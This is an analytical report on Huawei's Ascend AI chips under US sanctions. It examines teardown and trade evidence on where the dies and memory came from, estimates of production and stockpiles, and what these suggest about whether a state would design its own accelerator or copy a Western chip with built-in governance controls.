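# Huawei's Ascend AI chips under sanctions: what they show about whether a state would design its own chip or copy a governed Western one

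## The Ascend line, the sanctions, and the choice between designing and copying

Ascend is Huawei's line of AI accelerators, the chips on which companies train and run large AI models. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, released the first major one, the Ascend 910, in 2019. That same year, the United States imposed trade restrictions on Huawei. It has tightened them several times since, and Huawei has kept releasing Ascend chips throughout.

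Researchers and legislators in the United States have proposed building controls into Western AI chips, so that a chip could report its location or stop working without a valid licence. A state that rejected these controls could get the chips anyway and deal with the controls, copy the chip and leave them out, or have its own firms design a different chip. Whether the controls are worth building depends partly on which of these a state would choose. The Ascend chips are the obvious place to look for evidence, because China's industry has had to manage without legal access to the best Western AI chips, and there are hardware and trade records to examine.

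### How an AI accelerator is put together

People use "chip" for both a bare piece of silicon and the finished device on a circuit board, as the non-profit research institute Epoch AI notes in its 2026 comparison of Huawei with Nvidia, the American market leader. Here, "die" means the bare piece, and "chip" or "unit" means the finished device, which contains several dies.

The logic die does the arithmetic. Its speed depends on how many arithmetic units it holds, how fast they run, and whether data reaches them quickly enough to keep them busy. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of ordinary memory dies beside the logic die, supplies that data. Thousands of fine wires connect the two, far more than a circuit board could carry, so both sit on an interposer, a thin slab of silicon with dense copper wiring. The logic dies, HBM and interposer together make up the package.

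A logic die can only grow to about 850 mm², so designers who want more computing power put several in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of HBM. Big dies have a cost, though. Defects fall more or less at random across a silicon wafer, and in the simplest model the share of dies without one is

$$Y = e^{-A D}$$

where $A$ is the area of the die and $D$ the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose $D$ is 0.2 per square centimetre (a figure for illustration, not a measurement of any factory). A die of 665 mm² then comes out clean about 26% of the time, and one of 400 mm² about 45% of the time. Real designers do better than this, because they add spare circuits and switch off the broken ones, but the penalty for size remains, and it is worse on a less mature manufacturing process.

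Three or four companies can be involved in making one AI chip. The designer draws the logic die and usually writes the software used to program it. Nvidia does this for its own chips, with software named CUDA, and Huawei does it for Ascend, with CANN. A foundry manufactures the die. The best foundry is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's best is SMIC. A memory maker supplies the HBM, which until recently meant Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea or Micron in the United States, though CXMT in China is now starting to make it. The die and memory then have to be packaged together. Only the identity of the designer bears directly on whether a chip is a copy.

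### The five Ascend chips

The three newest rows below follow Epoch AI's account.

| Chip | Year | Logic dies | Foundry | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 910 | 2019 | 1 | TSMC | HBM |
| 910B | 2022–23 | 1 | SMIC, with some dies from TSMC | HBM |
| 910C | 2025 | 2, about 665 mm² each | TSMC for many, SMIC for others | HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix |
| 950PR | early 2026 | 2, about 400 mm² each | SMIC | 128 GB, probably not HBM |
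| 950DT | due late 2026 | 2, the same dies as the 950PR | SMIC | 144 GB of HBM |

The 950's dies are smaller than the 910C's, and Epoch AI guesses that Huawei wanted better yield (the share of dies that work) once it had to rely on SMIC. The 950 also comes in two versions with different memory. A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which takes a lot of traffic to and from memory. Huawei aimed the 950PR at the first stage and gave it what seems to be a relative of LPDDR, a cheaper and slower kind of memory than HBM that CXMT could already make in quantity. It kept the scarce HBM for the 950DT. The table's entry for the 950PR's memory is an inference, based partly on a purported photograph in which the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies to be HBM.

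The 950 is still a modest chip, with roughly half the arithmetic throughput of Nvidia's H100 from 2022.

### The controls, in order

Huawei announced the 910 in October 2018, before any of the measures described below, so sanctions did not start the Ascend line.

On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, added Huawei and 68 affiliates to its Entity List, including HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design arm (*Addition of Entities to the Entity List*, 2019). Nobody may send controlled American goods to a foreign organisation on the list without a licence, and the Bureau presumes that it will refuse any licence for these companies. As an example of its grounds, it cited an indictment over dealings with Iran.

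The listing left a large gap. It did not cover a chip that TSMC made in Taiwan from a Huawei design, because such a chip was mostly not an American good.

On 15 May 2020 the Bureau closed the loophole with the foreign direct product rule (Federal Register, 2020), which subjects some foreign-made items to American control. A foundry abroad needs a licence for a chip if a listed Huawei company produced the design and if the factory, or a piece of equipment essential to production there, is itself the product of specified US technology or software. Advanced foundries all depend on American tools, so in practice they always met the second condition. Any chip design that Huawei makes with controlled design software is also subject to US rules. Foundries could still ship chips already in production until 14 September 2020.

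The May 2020 version of the rule covered chips that Huawei designed, but it did not stop Huawei from buying chips designed by others. On 17 August 2020, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) extended the control to any deal in which a listed Huawei company is buyer, consignee or end user, and to items that go into parts that Huawei makes or orders. Huawei's cloud-computing companies joined the list on the same day.

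Until October 2022, Chinese firms other than Huawei could buy Nvidia's best chips and send their own designs to TSMC. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) ended that by imposing controls on the whole country in stages. Controls on chipmaking tools began on 7 October, limits on what Americans may do to help advanced Chinese chipmaking on 12 October, and the rules on foreign-made advanced chips on 21 October. A firm headquartered in China now also needs an American licence to send certain advanced chip designs abroad for manufacture if it created them with controlled software.

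The chip controls applied only to chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links between chips, so a chip could avoid them by staying below either one. According to a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Nvidia blew fuses on its A100 to slow the links, renamed the chip the A800, and kept selling it. In October 2023 the Bureau changed the thresholds to block the A800 and chips of comparable performance.

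On 2 December 2024 the Bureau added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to the controlled goods, including memory that Korean firms make with American technology. It gave exporters until the end of the month to comply with parts of the rule. Before the rule, Chinese buyers other than Huawei could legally import and stockpile HBM.

On 16 January 2025, the Bureau shifted the burden of proof to foundries, after dies that TSMC had made for an intermediary turned up inside Ascend chips. A foundry must now presume that any logic die made on a 16 nm-class process or better is a controlled AI chip, unless an approved designer or packaging firm vouches that it is not, for instance by certifying that the die has fewer than 30 billion transistors.

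The controls targeted Huawei's foundry first, then China's chipmaking tools and imported chips, then memory, then middlemen. They did very little to stop anyone in China from designing an accelerator, but they made it hard to get one manufactured well or to buy a better one.

### What a governed chip is

Of those measures, only Nvidia's fuses changed anything inside a chip, and Nvidia used them to get under a threshold. A governed chip is an AI chip with built-in functions that report or limit its use. The technical literature on such chips is small. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes building these functions on security features that phones and data-centre chips already have. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a RAND working paper from the same year by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues,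 works through two designs. With "offline licensing", the chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, which expires. With a "fixed set", the chip can form fast links only with a limited group of other chips, to stop buyers from joining small lots into a supercomputer.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (James Petrie and colleagues, 2025) went further. It proposed a tamper-resistant enclosure containing the accelerator and a second, auditable processor, which would monitor the accelerator and enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed on. Nobody sells anything like this for AI chips today.

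Location checks are the simplest version, and the one nearest to law. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key that never leaves the silicon and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives after a time $t$, the chip is at most

$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

away, where $c$ is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 km. A slow reply shows nothing much, since the chip may be far off or the network may be bad.

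All of these need a secret inside the chip, firmware that rejects unauthorised changes, and some obstacle to physical tampering. A copyist would leave those parts out. A buyer's promise or an inspector's yearly count of boxes may be good policy, but neither makes a chip governed, because neither adds anything to the chip that a copyist could remove.

### Where the American bills stand

The most important bill is the Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in late March 2026, days after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

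Accounts of that version disagree on whether it requires tracking. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* relays a press release from the House select committee on China that describes location verification as a requirement. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes a light-touch bill that forces neither location tracking nor remote shut-off on chipmakers and lets the Commerce Secretary waive parts of it. The bill's text supports ZDNet Korea's account. Rehman's blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) quotes the committee's wording, under which a "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits qualify. Rehman disclaims any legal training. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism and has up to a year after enactment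 to require it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, objected in March 2026 that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in November. He said Nvidia's own people had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about it.

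By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that the last committee chairman whose consent was needed had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Neither bill had passed yet. The chip bill, as it then stood, would have the Commerce Department require either a location-tracking or an inventory-monitoring mechanism on advanced AI chips sent abroad. The same week, Nvidia said it would make foreign companies that rent out its chips install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report where processors are.

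Whether the United States will soon have governed chips depends on what the Commerce Department requires. The silicon will be the same as before if the department accepts inventories, but if it asks for signed replies to pings, the chips will carry a key and firmware that somebody might want to remove.

Governed chips would also not be intended for China. Two other bills in the same package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and tighten the controls on chipmaking tools. Nvidia has stopped selling China even the older H200, for which it had licences. The tracking is meant to catch chips diverted from Malaysia or Singapore. For now, then, China would get governed chips mostly through smuggling, and no state has yet had to decide what to do about one it was free to buy. The Ascend evidence comes from a state that could not get chips, and a state that could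 get them but disliked the terms might behave differently.

### Three routes, and how to recognise them

A state, or firms it tolerates, could buy original governed chips through intermediaries and either accept the controls or defeat them. For ordinary chips, the evidence of such buying would be prosecutions, resale markets, and Nvidia hardware in Chinese data centres. US prosecutors supplied some in March 2026, when they charged three people with conspiring to smuggle AI chips worth billions of dollars to China. Prosecutions cover only the people who got caught, so they indicate a minimum level of smuggling. For governed chips, it would also matter whether originals were found running where they shouldn't be, with the location check or the licence disabled.

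Legal supply strongly affects smuggling. CSIS, citing reporting by The Information, found effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while China could buy the A800 openly. Buyers had little reason to risk prison for a slightly faster chip. Legal sales of a governed chip might reduce smuggling in the same way, if its controls bothered buyers no more than the A800's slow links did.

**Copying** means manufacturing another company's design without its governing functions. Under a microscope, such a chip would have the original's layout, block for block, with a gap or a change where the security circuits had been. It would probably run the original's software unmodified. Stolen design files in a court case would also be evidence of copying. Similar specifications would not be, and neither would a similar package, because placing logic dies next to stacked memory on an interposer is the standard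 way to build an accelerator.

A chip with its own layout and one stolen block is hard to classify. It counts here as designed rather than copied, even if a court would find theft, because nobody had to remove a governing function from it.

If no copies turn up, that is fair evidence that copying was not worthwhile, but much weaker evidence that nobody tried it. A copy that never worked would not have shipped, so teardown labs would not have had one to examine.

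A state designs its own chip when its firms draw the architecture and layout themselves, whoever manufactures the result. The signs would be a layout that matches no foreign chip, a separate instruction set with its own software, and published accounts of the design by the engineers responsible. Another sign would be design choices that address the firm's own constraints. On Epoch AI's reading, the 950's shrinking dies and two kinds of memory fit this description, because Huawei had to work around SMIC's defects and CXMT's limited output, and Nvidia did not. This suggests that Huawei designed the chip itself, but someone adapting a stolen design to SMIC's process would also have to make changes.

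Foreign-made dies in an Ascend chip aren't evidence against Huawei having designed it, since TSMC also manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs. The TSMC dies and Korean memory bear on whether Huawei could have built its design without help, a separate question that matters just as much to a state that wants independence. A chip can also combine routes, as a 910C with Korean HBM does, because it is a Huawei design made partly from original foreign components that somebody had to obtain.

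### Why one firm stands in for a state

A state would choose among these routes, while the evidence here is about a company, but Huawei is a reasonable stand-in for China. It is the country's leading designer of AI chips, and Epoch AI treats it as "a useful proxy" for China's progress towards making its own AI computing power. It is also close to the government's plans. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies, with the aim of making the country more than 70% self-sufficient across the semiconductor supply chain by 2028. CSIS, which reported the exchange, thought the prediction deserved to be taken seriously, though Ren had reason to sound optimistic when speaking to his head of state.

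Using Huawei as a stand-in for a state has several weaknesses, which bias the comparison in different directions. Huawei sells accelerators, so it has commercial reasons to design its own whether or not anyone offers it a governed alternative, and it had started doing so before the sanctions. It also had fewer options than other Chinese companies. Between September 2020 and October 2022, Huawei could neither use TSMC nor buy advanced foreign chips without a licence, while Alibaba or Tencent could do both. Huawei's choices in those years are therefore weak evidence of what a firm not on the US Entity List would have chosen, and weaker evidence of what a ministry would have chosen.

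China has other chip designers, including Cambricon and Moore Threads, and one of them could copy a Western chip while Huawei designed its own. A governed chip would mostly affect its buyers, the cloud companies and AI laboratories, which could choose between Ascend and Nvidia for some of this period.

The answer also depends on the state. China has SMIC, CXMT and a domestic market big enough to pay for a line of chips that trails the leader by years. Most of the countries that American tracking would cover have money but no foundry, so they could design an accelerator but not make it at home.

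## Where the dies and memory came from: teardowns and trade records

Huawei does not publicly name the companies that make the dies and memory in its Ascend chips. Outsiders have identified them by taking apart purchased chips and comparing the results with company statements, sanctions notices and trade estimates. This work leaves little doubt that many Ascend chips sold up to 2025 contained Taiwanese logic dies and Korean memory. The evidence for how many is much weaker, and the evidence for how much of the manufacturing SMIC did is weaker still.

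### How analysts work out who made a die

Analysts photograph and X-ray the package, then remove the packaging material to expose the dies. Most dies have tiny markings in the top metal layer, usually the designer's name or logo and often the year the layout was finished. On a logic die, these markings don't identify the foundry, because an Ascend die carries HiSilicon's name whether TSMC or SMIC manufactured it.

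To find the foundry, the analysts cut through the die and examine the exposed edge under an electron microscope. They measure pitch, the distance from one repeated feature to the next, for the transistors and the finest wires, and record the materials, the transistor shapes and the number of wiring layers. Then they compare these features with those of chips whose foundry they already know. The comparison works because a foundry sells the same manufacturing process to many customers, so all chips made with it share the same basic dimensions.

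A single measurement can mislead about how advanced a chip process is. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, opened its own laboratory in 2026 and started with the Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor that SMIC makes on its N+3 process. Tom's Hardware's *semianalysis opens its own chip teardown lab* reports that the Kirin's finest wires were 32.5 nm apart, compared with 36 nm in an Intel chip made on the much more advanced 18A process, but SMIC trailed Intel by 38% on transistor density.

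Memory is easier to attribute because Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron manufacture the dies they design. A name on the die, or a layout that matches a known product, therefore identifies the manufacturer.

Dates are harder to establish. The year on a die shows when the designer finished the layout, and a code on the package may show when the chip was assembled. The die could have sat in a warehouse for a year or more between those dates. If a company builds from a stockpile, a chip that reaches the market in 2025 can therefore show who supplied the company in 2023 without showing who supplies it now.

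### The 910B and the Sophgo orders

TechInsights (2025) says it analyzed the 910B's package and dies in 2024. That October, DIGITIMES Asia's *TSMC flags potential Huawei chip violation to US, raising export control concerns* reported that the firm had found a TSMC-made component inside. US rules had stopped TSMC from filling Huawei's orders four years earlier. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020, and it notified the US Commerce Department of a possible breach.

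TSMC itself went to the department after it received an order for something that resembled Huawei's processor, according to DIGITIMES Asia, which cites Reuters and Bloomberg. The resemblance has some bearing on whether Huawei copies. TSMC had manufactured the original 910 and also manufactures Nvidia's accelerators, so its engineers could have recognised either design, and they recognised Huawei's. This is weak evidence, though, because TSMC had already shipped a great many of these dies before anyone there raised the alarm, and it might also have missed an altered version of an Nvidia design.

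Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-mining machine maker Bitmain, placed the orders. Bloomberg later reported that Sophgo did not tell TSMC it would resell the dies to Huawei. TSMC cut Sophgo off, and the Commerce Department blacklisted it in January 2025. CSIS notes that a Taiwanese official, speaking anonymously to the New York Times, acknowledged that the chips had ended up with Huawei.

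TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Huawei* reproduces a statement in which Sophgo denies all of it, saying it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" and had given TSMC an investigation report to prove it. The blacklisting was an administrative decision, so no court had to weigh that denial against the department's evidence. But TSMC, which knows who its customers are, stopped supplying Sophgo.

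TSMC may still be fined for its part. In April 2025 Reuters reported that the United States was considering a fine of a billion dollars or more. A Dutch summary of the report, Tweakers' *Reuters: TSMC krijgt mogelijk miljard dollar boete voor verboden export chips*, cites an analyst who thought TSMC should not have taken the order because the risk of the chips reaching a company like Huawei was too high. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wrote soon afterwards as if the government were already assessing the fine.

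TSMC had not received such a fine by February 2026. That month the Bureau of Industry and Security settled with the American toolmaker Applied Materials for about $252 million, and Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* calls this the second-highest penalty the Bureau had ever imposed in a case of its own. The highest was the $300 million that the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 over sales to Huawei. A billion-dollar penalty for TSMC would have put Applied Materials third. No settlement with TSMC appears to have become public since.

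### The 910C

TechInsights announced on 25 August 2025 that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C and released them to subscribers. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) made the main findings public on 3 October. TSMC had made the logic dies, and the memory was HBM2E, an older generation of HBM. Bloomberg's full article adds that the Samsung memory was in one sample and the SK Hynix memory in another.

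TSMC replied that the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, with no newer die or more advanced technology, and that it had since halted manufacture and shipment. TSMC had a motive to say this because it faced a possible fine, but TechInsights had examined both chips and could check whether the dies matched. The claim also fits the design of the 910C, which puts two 910B dies in one package. The teardown is therefore good evidence that Huawei was still using TSMC's dies in 2025, but it gives no reason to think that TSMC was still making them.

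The TSMC dies in the 910C samples also contradict an earlier claim that neither the 910B nor the 910C had anything to do with TSMC. In March 2025, CSIS wrote that TSMC had made the dies for the 910B and that Huawei could use them in the 910C. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputed this, mainly by claiming that neither chip was connected to TSMC because Huawei had redrawn its logic die for SMIC after losing access to TSMC. According to the article, the dies that TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 were the original 910 design, and the 910C had only one logic die.

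Its point about redrawing still matters because a layout is tied to the dimensions of one foundry's process, so Huawei could not have sent the same files to TSMC and SMIC. The name "910B die" probably covers two physically different dies with the same architecture, which an analyst should be able to tell apart under a microscope.

That makes it possible to identify SMIC's dies, but nobody has published a count. Bloomberg speaks of "multiple samples" without giving a number. Suppose that SMIC made the dies for a share $s$ of all 910Cs, and that an analyst picks $n$ chips at random. The chance that every one of them contains TSMC dies is

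$$P = (1 - s)^n$$

If SMIC had supplied half of all 910Cs, there would be a 25% chance that two randomly chosen chips both contained TSMC dies. That chance would fall below 5% only if SMIC's share were above about 78%. The samples were also not random, because they came from the first months of mass shipment, when Huawei had a stockpile of TSMC dies to use up.

### How many dies TSMC made

Estimates of the die stockpile come from three sources. Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis report, puts the number above 2.9 million. Bloomberg's figure of 2.9 million also comes from SemiAnalysis, so it doesn't independently confirm that estimate. The Institute for Progress gives a larger figure with a wider scope.

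| Source | Date | Dies | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, from government officials | March 2025 | over 2 million | 910B dies held by Huawei |
| Institute for Progress | April 2025 | over 3 million | Dies that TSMC made for Chinese firms' AI work, only some of them in breach of US rules |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | over 2.9 million | Ascend dies that reached Huawei |

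All three figures are lower bounds, so they don't conflict, but the gap is large. A 910C takes two dies, so the officials' figure is enough for a million units and SemiAnalysis's for 1.45 million, before packaging losses. The officials may have counted only what they could document early in an investigation. SemiAnalysis had six more months, but it has not published how it reached its number, and it openly argues for stricter controls.

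The reported fine offers a rough check on both estimates. According to Mondaq, the maximum penalty in the Applied Materials case was twice the value of the transactions. If the same ceiling applied to TSMC, a billion-dollar fine would require at least $500 million worth of dies, or about $250 each for 2 million dies and $170 each for 2.9 million. Those are believable prices for a very large die on a 7 nm-class process. If TSMC had made only 200,000 dies, each would have had to cost at least $2,500. The check therefore favours a count in the millions, but it cannot distinguish 2 million from 2.9 million, and the billion-dollar figure came from unnamed sources.

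Patel and colleagues also suspect that Huawei could still get other chips made at TSMC in 2025. They believe TSMC was making the switches that link Ascend chips in Huawei's large systems, and was making Huawei's Kunpeng 930 server processor on a 5 nm-class process better than any Huawei has used for Ascend. If so, Huawei saved SMIC's capacity for accelerators. They offer much less public evidence for these claims than TechInsights has for the accelerators, and TSMC says it complies with all the export rules.

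### The American guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued guidance about the finished chips, naming the 910B, 910C and 910D. It warned that anyone who bought, sold, financed or used one without authorisation, in any country, risked breaking American export law. In its first press statement, the Bureau said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated the controls, but it soon replaced this with a warning about the risk.

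Under the rule on foreign-made goods, the Bureau presumes that Huawei designed these chips with American software or that a foundry made them with American equipment, and that nobody had the required licence. If so, the chip is the product of a violation, and anyone who knowingly deals in it commits another.

This presumption also covers dies from SMIC, so it doesn't depend on the Sophgo affair. SMIC's factories contain a good deal of American equipment. Applied Materials alone lawfully sold SMIC about $1.4 billion of it between 2016 and September 2020. The 2026 penalty against Applied Materials was for later, unlicensed shipments that its Korean subsidiary made or attempted.

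The guidance makes Ascend chips risky to buy outside China. Patel and colleagues report that Malaysia quickly distanced itself from any effort involving Ascend, which they attribute to export controls. A third country that disliked the controls on a governed American chip would take on a different legal risk by buying from Huawei instead.

### How the memory stockpile grew

Huawei needed a disguised order to get logic dies. Most of the memory, however, could enter China legally through buyers not on the Entity List, and the transactions breached export controls only when the memory reached Huawei.

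Patel and colleagues estimate that China acquired 13 million stacks of HBM, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. Samsung shipped 7 million of those in December 2024, after the United States announced its controls but before it fully enforced them. The remaining 1.6 million came from other suppliers and through other routes.

Samsung had spare HBM because it had struggled for years to get it approved for Nvidia's chips, and HBM is usually made for a particular processor. SemiAnalysis believes Samsung sold the memory to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. Buyers also had warning of the restriction, because Bloomberg had reported the plan in August 2024, and CSIS criticized the US government for losing the element of surprise. CSIS's industry sources said Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM for at least a year of planned production, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell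 companies.

At eight stacks per 910C, 13 million stacks would be enough for about 1.6 million units, and the TSMC dies would be enough for about 1.45 million. These figures are close, as one would expect if Huawei was buying both parts for one production plan, or if SemiAnalysis had used one estimate to inform the other. The 13 million stacks are also a total for all of China, and other Chinese chip designers will have wanted some of them.

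TechInsights found Samsung memory in one 910C sample and SK Hynix memory in another, but two samples are too few to show how much each company supplied. If Samsung supplied 88% of the stacks, as these figures imply, and SK Hynix the rest, two chips picked at random would have different suppliers about a fifth of the time.

Both companies deny selling to Huawei. SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions. Samsung said that it follows the American rules and has no business relationship with the entities named in them. Both statements are consistent with the teardown, because the companies could have sold the memory to another buyer in China.

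An indirect route is more or less the only plausible one for the SK Hynix memory. DIGITIMES reported on 2 July 2020 that the company had begun mass production of HBM2E, and the American ban on supplying Huawei took full effect about ten weeks later. Unless Huawei bought SK Hynix's first HBM2E output and kept it for five years, the memory in that 910C passed through another buyer. SK Hynix memory also turned up in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in 2023. SK Hynix said then too that it had made no transactions with Huawei. According to The Asia Business Daily's *'SK Bandochae' in Huawei's New Phone... Samsung Memory Can't Be Assured Either*, people in the industry suspected either a purchase before the 2020 sanctions or a leak through distributors. In both cases the teardown identified the manufacturer but not the seller.

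During the 2025 trade talks, China asked the United States to relax controls on HBM. Patel and colleagues point out that it did not ask for access to TSMC or lithography machines, and they read this as a sign that memory had become the scarcer part. A negotiator might also leave out a request that has no chance of success, but their reading fits their estimate that Huawei would run short of foreign HBM by the end of 2025.

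Patel and colleagues say that Samsung HBM kept reaching China after the deadline, in early 2025, through two firms they name. They say this trade seems to have stopped after they exposed it, but accept that other sources may exist.

### The 950, and the memory for what follows it

There seems to be no public teardown of the 950 yet, so its foundry and memory maker can only be inferred. The foundry is easier to infer. The 950's logic dies are smaller than the 910C's and have a new layout, so they cannot have come from the Sophgo stockpile. Since January 2025, American rules have also made it much harder to get a large die from TSMC under another company's name. SMIC is therefore the likely manufacturer, as Epoch AI also expects.

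Which SMIC process Huawei used is less clear. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) confirmed that SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on N+3, but judged the process unsuitable for data-centre chips. Because the process is new and SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which ASML is barred from selling to China, TechInsights expects low yields on chips much larger than a phone processor. If that is right, the 950 uses an older process, which a teardown could show by measuring the pitch alone.

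The memory is more disputed. Huawei launched the 950PR on 20 March 2026, and TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM* describes the chip's memory as Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI doubts that the 950PR has HBM at all. "In-house" might mean that Huawei designed the memory and CXMT or another firm manufactured it, and only opening the package would show who made the dies in the stack.

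By November 2026, there were reports that Huawei still needed South Korean memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation by The Information, which reported that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship chip, the Ascend 960DT, would run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory. Huawei had also reportedly asked some of them to find that memory themselves. The reporters spoke to smugglers, Huawei customers and people familiar with Huawei's supply chain. Samsung and SK Hynix both said they comply with the export rules, and SK Hynix repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since 2020.

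The Next Web, which published Stan's article, had not verified the report, and The Information called the extent of the smuggling unclear. TechRadar criticized the account for relying on anonymous dealers and giving no shipment volumes, seizures or company names. A price quoted by a broker in Shenzhen allows a guess at the scale. The broker said that a unit of HBM3E, a newer generation than the memory in the 910C, now cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. This is one dealer's price, and demand for memory in the rest of the world may explain some of the rise. But if smugglers were bringing in anything like the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024, the price would hardly have risen so much.

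## How many Ascend chips have been made, and how many without foreign parts

Public totals for Ascend production come from governments, analysts and unnamed people who know Huawei's plans. For 2025 they range from 200,000 to 805,000, partly because the sources counted different things. Nobody seems to have published a 2025 count of chips with no foreign die, but Epoch AI has published enough of its model to calculate one for 2026.

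### The estimates for 2025

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department said that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, compares that figure with an estimate of 300,000 to 400,000 from people familiar with Huawei's plans. McGuire based his own forecast on a middle case, in which Huawei made 400,000 910Cs in 2025, and a case he considered aggressive, in which it made 800,000, double the highest public estimate he knew of.

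Three months earlier, in September 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had published a higher estimate. They put Ascend shipments at 507,000 units in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. McGuire credits SemiAnalysis with a forecast of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025. The SemiAnalysis article gives 250,000 to 300,000, but for 2026, and only if Huawei has to rely on Chinese HBM. McGuire's extreme case is therefore close to what SemiAnalysis expected.

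Epoch AI also estimates 800,000 Ascend chips for 2025, but it takes several of its inputs from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not fully independent.

IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* relays a Bloomberg story in which people familiar with the matter said Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025. *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, an October 2026 Reuters story by Baptista and Pan, cites a count by the market-research firm IDC of more than 300,000 Huawei accelerators shipped in the first half of 2025 alone.

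| Source | Published | Figure for 2025 | What it covers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | June 2025 | 200,000 | AI chips that China would make | None given |
| People familiar with Huawei's plans, cited by McGuire | 2025 | 300,000–400,000 | Huawei's AI chips | Company plans |
| Patel and colleagues | September 2025 | 805,000 | All Ascend units | Model of die and memory supply |
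| Bloomberg, relayed by IEEE ComSoc | September 2025 | about 300,000 | 910Cs only | Company plans |
| McGuire | December 2025 | 400,000 and 800,000 | 910Cs only | Two assumed cases |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 800,000 | All Ascend units | Own estimate |
| IDC, cited by Baptista and Pan | October 2026 | over 300,000 in six months | Huawei accelerators shipped in China | Market tracking |

Bloomberg's figure leaves out the 910B. Patel and colleagues count 152,000 units other than the 910C in 2025. Excluding those units reduces the gap between their estimate and that of Bloomberg's sources from 500,000 chips to about 350,000.

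Counts of dies are also easy to mistake for counts of finished chips, and each 910C contains two dies. Bloomberg's sources said that Huawei could produce up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, which is enough for only 800,000 910Cs. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs in 2025. McGuire takes this to mean 1.5 million dies, and he is probably right, because Patel and colleagues also calculate that Huawei would have finished about 1.2 million chips that year if it had had enough memory for all its dies. SMIC alone therefore can't have been making 1.5 million finished chips.

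Bloomberg's sources counted dies that Huawei already had in stock. So did Patel and colleagues, who think output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without TSMC's dies. The Commerce Department may not have counted the stockpiled dies. If officials meant only chips with Chinese-made dies, their estimate of 200,000 and SemiAnalysis's 805,000 could both be right. But Patel and colleagues treat the 200,000 as an estimate of the same thing, and think it is far too low.

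IDC's count is the best evidence against the lowest totals. If Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the first half of the year, it can hardly have shipped only 200,000 in the whole year, and a total of 400,000 would mean that shipments fell by more than two-thirds in the second half. But IDC may have counted small inference chips that the other estimates leave out.

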